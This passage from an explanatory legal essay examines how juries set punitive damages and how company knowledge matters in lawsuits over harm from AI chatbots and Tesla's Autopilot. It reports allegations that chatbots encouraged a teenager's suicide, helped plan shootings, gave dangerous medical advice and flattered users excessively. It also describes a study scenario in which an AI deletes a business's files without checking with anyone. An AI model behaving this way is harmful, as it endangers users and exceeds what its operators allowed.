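Rachlinski would avoid hindsight bias by judging companies more often against the customs of their industry, which exist before the accident. The usual objection is that an entire industry can be careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Custom would also be an unreliable standard for chatbots, because companies have had little time to develop any. Other scholars have proposed requiring clear and convincing evidence of negligence, but that would also defeat many plaintiffs whose cases don't depend on hindsight.

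In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, the most effective remedy was for an expert to state how likely the harm had been beforehand. Asking participants to make their own estimate before they learned the outcome helped only slightly. Real experts often disagree about that probability, and each side would choose an expert whose figure helped its case. A dated estimate from the company's own files is harder to dispute, because the people who wrote it did not know the outcome. In the chatbot case, the tester's report would keep jurors from imagining that the company had expected far more than 3 harmful replies in 10,000, and the company from claiming that it had expected none.

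## When knowledge leads to punishment

Punitive damages generally require conscious disregard of a risk, so jurors can find that the chatbot company should have foreseen the harm and still award the family only compensation. Jurors who do find conscious disregard must then choose an amount, and they have much less legal guidance for that than for the finding.

### The second phase

Many states let a company ask for a split trial. In California, jurors first decide whether the company is liable, how much compensation it owes and whether its conduct justifies punishment. They hear about its finances only afterward, when they set the punitive award. Florida follows a similar order if a party asks in time, Arizona leaves the choice to the judge, and Alabama holds a single trial, according to *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004).

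The same jurors usually hear both phases, so they have already seen the documents when the second begins. In the chatbot case, the family's lawyer would add evidence of the company's profits and ask for a specific amount. The company could show that the filter is now running, call an expert on what it can afford, and suggest a lower amount.

Jurors hear about a company's wealth because a fine that would cripple a small company might have no effect on a large one. *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that company size had a pronounced effect on the sums people chose. MacCoun's mock jurors ignored an individual's wealth when deciding liability and compensation, so jurors may use wealth mainly where the law invites them to. Some economists object that a large company shouldn't pay more than a small one for the same harm. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort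 Juries Punish Competently?*, replies that punishment is also meant to hurt, and the same sum hurts a rich company less.

Deciding punitive damages in a separate second phase doesn't always keep jurors from punishing the defendant in the first. Greene describes an experiment in which mock jurors let the defendant's bad conduct affect compensation, which should depend only on the plaintiff's losses. Other experiments found no such effect. Diamond and Salerno suggest that jurors who have no chance to award punitive damages may increase the compensation instead.

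### Whether jurors apply the test for recklessness

In 1998 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne published a study of how jurors use the instructions on punitive damages. They showed 121 six-person mock juries in Denver a summary of one of four real cases. The instructions made the juries consider five elements:

- whether the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly
- whether it was conscious of a particular grave danger
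- whether that danger came about
- whether it disregarded the danger when deciding what to do
- whether doing so was a gross departure from ordinary care

In the chatbot case, the viewer log is relevant to the second element, and the reason for leaving out the filter is relevant to the fourth and fifth.

The juries discussed an average of 3.13 elements and reached a conclusion on 2.78. Juries that discussed fewer elements were more likely to award punitive damages. Of all the juries, 58% voted for punitive damages, although the courts had ultimately ruled them out in all four real cases. When the researchers later tested jurors on the instructions, the median score was 5%, and 30% of jurors got nothing right.

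The verdicts are weak evidence that the juries were wrong. All four cases had ended without punitive damages, so the juries could err only by being too harsh. Feigenson points out that the trial judges in two of the cases had thought punishment appropriate. Vidmar adds that the summary of one case contained 30 sentences favoring the plaintiff and three favoring the defendant.

The skipped elements are more worrying, because that finding doesn't depend on which verdict was right. Some juries may have thought an element too obvious to discuss, such as whether the danger had come about, and the test may have been unusually hard. Diamond and Salerno report that 79% of jurors' comments about the law in the recorded Arizona trials were correct, and that other jurors explicitly corrected almost half of the mistakes. But those were ordinary injury cases with simpler law. A verdict form with a separate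 question for each element would at least make it harder to skip one.

### Shared outrage, erratic sums

The Denver study became a chapter in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (2002), by Cass Sunstein, Hastie, Payne, Schkade and Kip Viscusi. The book collects experiments with more than 8,000 people and over 600 mock juries.

In the experiment by Kahneman and his colleagues, 899 people read short accounts of injuries. They rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and how severely it should be punished, then named a dollar award. The researchers simulated juries by drawing random groups of 12 people and using each group's median answer as its verdict. Across the cases, the correlation between pairs of juries was 0.86 to 0.89 for the outrage and punishment ratings and 0.42 for the dollar awards, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

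This is probably because the rating scales had a top and a bottom, while dollar amounts have no upper limit. Two jurors who both consider the chatbot company's conduct "very bad" may award $500,000 and $50 million, and the instructions give them no way to tell which is closer. Feigenson thinks 0.42 is respectable for such an open-ended judgment, since it is about as strong as the link between law school admission scores and first-year grades, but it is little help to a company trying to predict one verdict.

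A larger experiment tested whether deliberation helps. More than 3,000 people each named an award and then deliberated in groups of six. Of the juries that awarded anything, 83% chose more than the median their members had named beforehand, and 27% matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had named. The researchers called this increase the "severity shift". Deliberation also made awards less predictable. In the five cases with the highest awards, the median was $10 million, but one jury in ten gave $510,000 or less and one in ten gave $29 million or more.

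Averaging explains part of the shift toward higher awards. Suppose six jurors favor $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million, $3 million and $30 million. The median is $2 million but the average is $6.5 million, so a jury that averaged these figures would seem to have become harsher. But averaging can't produce an award above the highest figure. The researchers suggested that jurors who want to punish a company more have an easier argument to make than those who want to punish it less. Feigenson offers a kinder explanation, that jurors heard good reasons to punish that they hadn't thought of.

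Jurors also rely on the numbers they are given. In another experiment, people learned that a company had already paid $24.5 million over a chemical spill. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiffs' lawyer asked for between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer asked for between $50 million and $150 million.

### A formula that jurors didn't follow

Economists have proposed replacing outrage with a calculation. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell start from the fact that companies don't pay for all the harm they cause, because some victims never sue or lose when they should win. If a company pays for only a share *p* of the injuries, each award should include punitive damages equal to the compensation multiplied by

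(1 − p) ÷ p.

Suppose the chatbot seriously injures ten users, who each lose $1 million, but only one sues and wins. With *p* at 10%, the multiplier is 9, so the company pays $1 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages. The total equals the losses of all ten users.

Viscusi gave mock jurors these instructions with a table of multipliers, and 85% either gave no figure for deterrence or gave the wrong one. When they should have multiplied by 99, they typically multiplied by less than two. Viscusi took this as a sign that many people can't or won't do the arithmetic. Feigenson blames the instructions, which were long and abstract. Many people may also reject the idea behind the instructions, because they think a company that knowingly endangered people deserves punishment even if every victim has been paid.

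### What the mock trials left out

Vidmar argues that we can learn little about real juries from these experiments. In the severity-shift study, a typical "trial" about a child who swallowed medicine after a safety cap failed was 13 sentences long, and only two of them gave the company's side. Jurors who had almost nothing to discuss in the company's favor would naturally become harsher as they deliberated. The experiment on lawyers' requests included no defense argument and no figure from the company.

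Both omissions matter. In research on compensation for pain and suffering, a defense counteroffer generally lowered awards, although a very low one raised them. A longer mock trial over exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal, presented both sides on video for two and a half hours. Michael Saks, one of its researchers, told Vidmar that when a single trial covered all the issues, deliberating juries could be expected to award less than individual jurors would. Diamond and Salerno also criticize the severity-shift study for dropping 108 of its 509 juries because they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. The dropped juries may have included some with members who resisted a high award.

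Exxon paid for much of this research, as it had for the railroad experiment, and cited it in its Exxon Valdez appeal. In 2008, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the studies in that case because of the funding.

Although the critics have shown that nobody should read the dollar figures, or the size of the severity shift, as predictions about real trials, they haven't shown that jurors can turn blame into money consistently. Feigenson, who objects to much of the book's tone, still considers the finding of unpredictability reliable. He supports the book's most modest proposal, to keep awards within the range of those in similar cases, but would let jurors choose the figure within that range.

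### How often real juries punish

The most detailed national figures, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2011), cover roughly 25,000 state trials over injuries and contracts in 2005. Plaintiffs sought punitive damages in 12% of these trials and received them in 700, or 5% of all trials that plaintiffs won. Of the winners who had asked for punitive damages, 30% received them. The median punitive award was $64,000, and 13% were $1 million or more.

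Vidmar and Mary Rose found only 20 punitive awards in Florida product cases between 1988 and 2000, and most of those they examined involved asbestos. The median punitive award was about $667,000, and the typical one was 0.8 times the compensation.

These numbers show that punitive damages are rare, but not that jurors are reluctant to punish a company with damaging files. Such a company has good reason to settle before a verdict, as Meta did in Oakland. Vidmar and Rose thought most of the Florida awards had a plausible legal basis, but cases that reach a verdict may differ from those that settle.

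Plaintiffs often collect less than the jury awards. Vidmar cites a 1991 estimate by Viscusi that plaintiffs in product cases received 29% of the original punitive award. In at least half of the 20 largest Florida awards, the plaintiff received a reduced payment or nothing. *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* reports that most companies appealed awards of $100 million or more, but reversals were uncommon. A company can still pay less than the award without winning a reversal, because it can use the threat of an appeal to negotiate a lower payment.

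### Whether judges would do it differently

In one of Viscusi's experiments, an airline refused to make a $2,000 repair that would have prevented an expected loss of $1,500. The airline wasn't negligent under the Hand formula because the repair cost more than the expected loss, but 84% of ordinary people still wanted to punish it. About 30% of judges also departed from the formula and wanted to punish the airline, and that share rose to 69% when the accident killed 290 people.

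Evidence from real trials is less clear. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues, 2002) examined nearly 9,000 trials from 1996 in 45 large counties and found no substantial difference between judges and juries in how often they awarded punitive damages or in how the awards related to compensation. *Punitive Damages* (Hersch and Viscusi, 2004) used data from the same survey and concluded that juries awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than judges did. It also found that juries made 95% of the 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million that it counted.

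Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues (2006), in *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages*, added trials from 1992 and 2001. The table covers cases the plaintiff won.

| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with punitive damages | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Median ratio of punitive damages to compensation | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average punitive award | $3.0 million | $0.46 million |
| Share of punitive awards of $1 million or more | 12.3% | 3.0% |

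Judges and juries typically make similar awards, but their largest awards differ, and much of the dispute is about which to emphasize. Juries also hear different cases, because plaintiffs who choose a jury tend to ask for more money. Hersch and Viscusi tried to correct for this, but nobody has assigned real cases to judges and juries at random. Eisenberg and his colleagues also found that judges punished more often than juries in cases of bodily injury, apart from road accidents, while juries punished more often in other cases. A company sued over a user's injury therefore can't assume that a judge would be less likely to punish it, though it has better reason to fear an enormous award from a jury.

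### Limits on the sum

The trial judge is the first check on an excessive award and can order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts a lower figure. In 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded Dewayne Johnson, a groundskeeper who had used Roundup, $39 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to match the compensation. In 2020 an appeal court reduced both to about $10 million each.

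Judges compare punitive damages with compensatory damages as a ratio largely because of the US Supreme Court. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punishment compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. What the company knew matters again at this stage, because disregard for other people's safety makes conduct more reprehensible.

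*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers. The Utah courts had approved $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the award and wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would be constitutional. It allowed for higher ratios when terrible conduct causes a small financial loss, and suggested that 1:1 might be the limit when compensation is substantial. The Utah Supreme Court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

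Limiting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages makes awards more predictable but fits poorly with the goal of deterrence. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a ratio of 9:1 is enough only if the company pays for at least a tenth of the harm it causes. If it pays for 1%, the right ratio would be 99:1.

In the 2008 Exxon Valdez case, the Supreme Court limited the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages to 1:1 for maritime cases of that kind, partly because studies put the median ratio below that. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, object that a median should not be used as an upper limit. Half of all awards lie above the median, and some of those punish worse conduct.

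Another limit is that jurors may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the case. The Supreme Court set this limit by five votes to four in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). Jesse Williams had smoked for decades and died of lung cancer. An Oregon jury awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think about how many other smokers like him there had been in the state. Under the ruling, jurors may still consider the danger to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, writing of this distinction that "this nuance eludes me". The Oregon Supreme Court later upheld the award on other grounds.

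Jurors in the chatbot case would have to draw the same distinction. They could treat 600 harmful replies a month as a reason to think worse of the company's decision, but couldn't multiply the family's losses by the number of other users hurt. Mock jurors are poor at following instructions to use evidence for only one purpose, so a judge might do better to review the amount they award afterwards than to rely on the instruction.

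State legislatures have also limited punitive damages. By 2011, more than 30 had raised the standard of proof, and some had capped awards, diverted part of them to state funds or let judges decide the amount, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy (2011). Georgia exempts product cases from its cap but allows only one punitive award for the same conduct, and the state takes 75% of it. If one family won punitive damages from the chatbot company there, later families could not win them for the same conduct.

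Feigenson notes research showing that jurors who learn of a cap on damages treat it as a starting point, which raises the average award.

Florida's cap on punitive damages depends on what the company's leaders knew. The usual cap is the greater of three times the compensation or $500,000. It rises to the greater of four times the compensation or $2 million if the company acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a policymaker actually knew that the conduct was dangerous and likely to injure someone. There is no cap if the company specifically intended to harm the plaintiff. If the chatbot user's family won $2 million in compensation, proof that the head of product knew of the danger and left out the filter purely for profit would raise the cap from $6 million to $8 million.

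## Trials over harm from AI systems

As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided a case over harm from a chatbot. The closest guide to how jurors might decide one is a 2025 verdict against Tesla over its driver-assistance software. Many chatbot cases are pending. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 earlier suits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm. Survivors of a Canadian school shooting filed 30 more at the start of September, and OpenAI faced another 13 complaints in one week of October.

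### Where the chatbot cases stand

One of the first cases began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, including one that Google had helped the company while knowing that its product was dangerous. Judges must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a claim, so the ruling is not a finding about what either company knew. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, about ten months before a jury was due to hear her case.

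Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their *Complaint* (2025) demands a jury trial and brings claims for design defect, failure to warn and negligence, among others. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

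In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI and recommended that a single judge in San Francisco handle them. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put the 12 cases on hold until the courts assigned that judge. The Raines' case appears to have no trial date yet. More suits are likely to join the group, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, whose lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. A related case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead separately in federal court after a judge refused to dismiss or pause it (Courthouse News).

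States have sued OpenAI too, each in its own courts. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. These claims resemble New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. The states probably won't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any one person's death.

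The Federal Trade Commission, which is still investigating, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena isn't evidence that a company broke the law, and investigations don't involve juries. But sworn testimony about who knew of an incident, and when, would be very useful to private plaintiffs if they could obtain it in discovery.

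### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, not services. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas its characters expressed. Other courts may disagree. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

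Some argue that a chatbot is a product because a company designs it once, releases it to millions of people and is far better placed than they are to find its dangers. Courts gave much the same reasons for adopting strict liability. Others argue that it is not, because it produces words, and courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law. But the judges suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product.

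Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Judge Conway was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, and that the victim's widow argues it cannot protect the company's conduct.

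If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the usual tests for design defects may fit even when nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, though developers may argue otherwise. The engineers at the invented chatbot company might be unable to explain the three harmful replies, but leaving out the filter was an ordinary design decision.

Whether a chatbot is classified as a product or a service affects how much the company's knowledge matters. If it is a product, a California jury could apply the consumer-expectation test, which probably doesn't depend on what the company knew. If it is a service, plaintiffs have to rely mainly on negligence, and the company's knowledge becomes central. Plaintiffs can still win on negligence, as K.G.M. did after Judge Kuhl refused to let the social media plaintiffs bring product liability claims.

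The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI systems, that companies release from December 9, 2026. American judges will have to decide case by case whether product liability law covers AI systems, usually before a jury hears any evidence.

### The verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from traffic, but the driver must stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn.

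Nobody at Tesla could have predicted that McGee would drop his phone, but the plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much and stopped watching the road. In 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida and the Tesla's driver died, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers stop such systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was for highways without cross traffic, but McGee could use it on a road that ended at an intersection. The recommendation was strong evidence of knowledge because, more than a year before McGee's crash, a government agency had identified both the danger and a way to reduce it.

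Jurors also heard public statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla later objected that letting jurors hear them was unfair (Electrek (2026)). In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer Brett Schreiber said that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Marketing is weak evidence that a company knew of a danger, but it can show that the company encouraged drivers to rely on the system, which makes it harder to blame the drivers alone. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake.

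A dispute over the car's data may have hurt Tesla as well. Tesla said it could not find data the car had recorded during the crash, until an expert the plaintiffs hired recovered it from the car's computer, The Washington Post reported. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything. Although the data showed what the car had detected, not what Tesla knew about its drivers, jurors who suspect a company of concealing one thing may more readily believe that it concealed another.

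Tesla blamed McGee. It said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jurors found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. They put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. They added $200 million in punitive damages. That award could be large even though the jurors blamed McGee more, because punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, not on its share of responsibility.

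Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. That argument relies on industry custom, which Learned Hand declined to treat as decisive in the tugboat case.

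The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the $243 million Autopilot verdict against Tesla, or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million and reduce the punitive damages by $72 million. If it were based on the plaintiffs' full losses, it would be about $387 million and the punitive damages would not change.

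Tesla had won earlier trials, and one verdict can't establish how jurors generally treat this kind of evidence. In 2023 a jury in Riverside, California, considered the death of Micah Lee, whose Tesla had veered off a highway. The plaintiffs, Lee's estate and his passengers, had a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed an incorrect steering command as a potential problem. Tesla replied that engineers write such analyses to imagine everything that might go wrong, and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. Reuters reported that nine of the 12 jurors found no manufacturing defect. The document couldn't help the plaintiffs much unless jurors believed that the software had caused the crash.

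### The records jurors will see

Autopilot and chatbots both rely on AI, but much of the evidence in the chatbot cases will be new to jurors. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs will probably ask for internal safety evaluations, records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and messages about product plans.

An evaluation can show how often a model failed in testing. It is usually the best evidence that a company could expect a certain kind of harm, but it covers only the version and the kind of conversation that the company tested. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Good results from short test conversations are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was safe for a teenager who talked to it for months. Because the post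 came out after Adam's death in April 2025, the Raines would still have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the weakness by then.

A system card, the document an AI company publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, has a publication date, and the company can hardly deny that it knew by then of the risks the card describes. In August 2024 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which discussed the risk of users becoming emotionally reliant on it. OpenAI could reply that emotional reliance is a very different risk from suicide. It could also cite the card as evidence that it had been open about the risk, although a warning there probably reaches few teenagers.

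Incident logs record what has gone wrong with real users, so they can show that a company had notice of similar dangers. The October state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those admissions should help Iowa, which brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, but they would help little in a case brought by parents whose child received dangerous advice.

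Flagged conversations may show that a company knew about a particular user. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose conversations with ChatGPT had started a debate among senior staff, according to Futurism. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors allege that OpenAI knew she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Claims Journal (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

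The staff debate would be good evidence that people at OpenAI had read at least some of the conversations. It would not prove that they knew of a plan, because people can write disturbing things without intending to act on them. To decide whether staff knew of a plan, jurors would have to examine the conversations, which a California judge ordered released in December (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). They could also compare what staff did with OpenAI's stated policy of notifying the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

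OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It offers these figures as evidence that the safeguards worked. The plaintiffs could use them to argue that OpenAI's software detected something wrong more than 1,800 times.

Courts haven't settled whether a company knows what only its software has detected. If no employee saw the 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages, the Raines would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI actually knew he was in danger. They could more easily argue that OpenAI should have known, since it had built a system to find such messages. For punitive damages in California, they would need to connect the failure to an officer, director or managing agent, perhaps through a decision not to act on flags in general. The Raines'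 law firm, Edelson (2026), says that in another of its cases a human reviewer restored an account that OpenAI had flagged. If the firm can prove that, it can show jurors a person's decision as well as an automatic flag.

Warnings from staff can show that somebody understood what the numbers meant. Their value depends on how specific they were, who received them and when. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later acknowledged releasing the update because other tests looked good, even though some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off. A plaintiff could call this an ignored warning, though "slightly off" is vague. OpenAI released the update about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so the episode is poor evidence of what the company knew in time to help him. It would be much stronger evidence for someone harmed by a flattering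 chatbot in 2026.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm or a particular one

The invented chatbot company's lawyer could truthfully say that nobody there had heard of the user before he was harmed, and the family's lawyer could truthfully reply that the company should have expected to harm someone like him. If one harmful reply in 200 leads to a serious injury, the chance of at least one such injury in a given month is about 95%, although the chance that any particular crisis conversation leads to one is only 1.5 in a million.

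The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has focused its defense on this particular gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. On December 7 OpenAI made a similar argument when it asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, saying it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The best-known source of that duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient threatens.

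Practical arguments support OpenAI's position. People write about violence for many innocent reasons, including fiction, games and news. A company that reported every alarming conversation would overwhelm the police and invade its users' privacy. And if knowing that some users will do harm were enough to make a company liable, a phone company might have to answer for every crime its customers plan by phone.

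Plaintiffs argue that companies have known about the general danger for some time. A National Law Review article predicts that they will describe these harms as a "foreseeable and documented risk class", and argues that companies can no longer win by saying they couldn't have known. Some case law supports looking at the general danger. *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011) concerned a driver who died after hitting a truck parked beside a California freeway. The California Supreme Court said that judges deciding whether a duty exists should ask whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause that kind of harm. Jurors consider the details of the particular accident later, when they decide whether the defendant was careless.

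Florida law also distinguishes duty from causation. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a worker was injured when his machine cut an underground electric cable in an area that the power company had marked as safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when conduct creates a general zone of foreseeable risk, while causation depends on the specific facts. In the Florida State University case, the plaintiff can therefore use the general danger to establish a duty, and OpenAI can argue that this shooting was too remote from anything ChatGPT did.

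How specific a company's knowledge must be should depend on what the plaintiff says it ought to have done. A filter protects every user, so a company has good reason to build one once it knows how often its chatbot fails, even if it doesn't know who will be harmed. A company would need evidence about a particular person to report them to the police. This makes the Raines' claim that ChatGPT lacked safeguards less vulnerable to OpenAI's argument than a claim that OpenAI should have warned the police about a gunman. The Tesla plaintiffs also argued for a general precaution, so it didn't matter that Tesla had never heard of George McGee.

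The parties can still disagree about the class of harm. Plaintiffs will define it broadly, as harm to vulnerable users, and companies will define it narrowly. In October 2026 a couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to come off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tests that found cruel replies to people in crisis would be weak evidence that OpenAI should have expected this death, but tests that found dangerous medical advice would be much stronger. National Law Review is therefore too quick to dismiss the defense that a company couldn't have known, which remains available for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to look for.

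Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, so the dispute over duty may end some cases before they reach a jury. If the Tumbler Ridge suits survive, Canadian rather than American jurors might hear them, because OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

### When jurors blame the AI

Some jurors may think the chatbot is at fault. It can't pay damages and won't appear on the verdict form, so jurors have to assign its share of the blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives that share.

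Researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. In one, a fraudster used an AI copy of someone's voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney problems was harmed by a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from a chatbot. In the third, an editor gave an AI system an author's manuscript, which later leaked. In the last, an AI system deleted a business's files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

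Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Nearly 40% blamed the AI over the manuscript and 37% over the deleted files, compared with 16% over the fake kidnapping and 10% over the diet. The researchers had written the first two cases so that the company helped cause the harm, and the other two so that it did not. One participant who blamed the AI for the deleted files pointed out that it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more capable of planning and self-control blamed the AI slightly more, but this relationship was weak and could have been due to chance.

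Participants blamed the AI system in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to someone other than the company once the AI was no longer an option. It went to the user in 31 cases, the victim in 23 and both in 17.

The 73% figure may overstate the shift. Several participants first assigned 10% of the fault over the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company had to answer for its AI, the second division would be 10% to the victim, 55% to the company and 35% to the user. If a participant simply scaled up the remaining shares to total 100%, it would be about 12%, 47% and 41%. That participant hasn't become harsher on the victim, but the first method still counts some of the blame as having moved. Measured against the scaled-up shares, extra blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of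 95 judgments (27%).

Both standards are defensible. An employer is liable for an employee's whole share of the fault, and an AI system is arguably similar to an employee. But when a defendant is bankrupt, American courts that divide its share among the remaining parties generally do so in proportion to their fault.

The difference can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror in the invented chatbot case thinks the company is 40% at fault, the user 30% and the chatbot 30%. If the juror assigns the chatbot's share to the company, the company is 70% at fault and owes the family $1.4 million of a $2 million loss. If the juror instead scales up the company's and user's shares in proportion, the company is 57% at fault and owes about $1.14 million. In a real trial, nobody would see which method the juror used, because the verdict form would not mention the chatbot's share.

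The experiment has some weaknesses. The first questionnaire listed the AI system as a possible culprit, which may have encouraged people to blame it. The experiment also lacked a group that simply answered the same questions twice, so some of the shift in answers could be people changing their minds on their own. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate.

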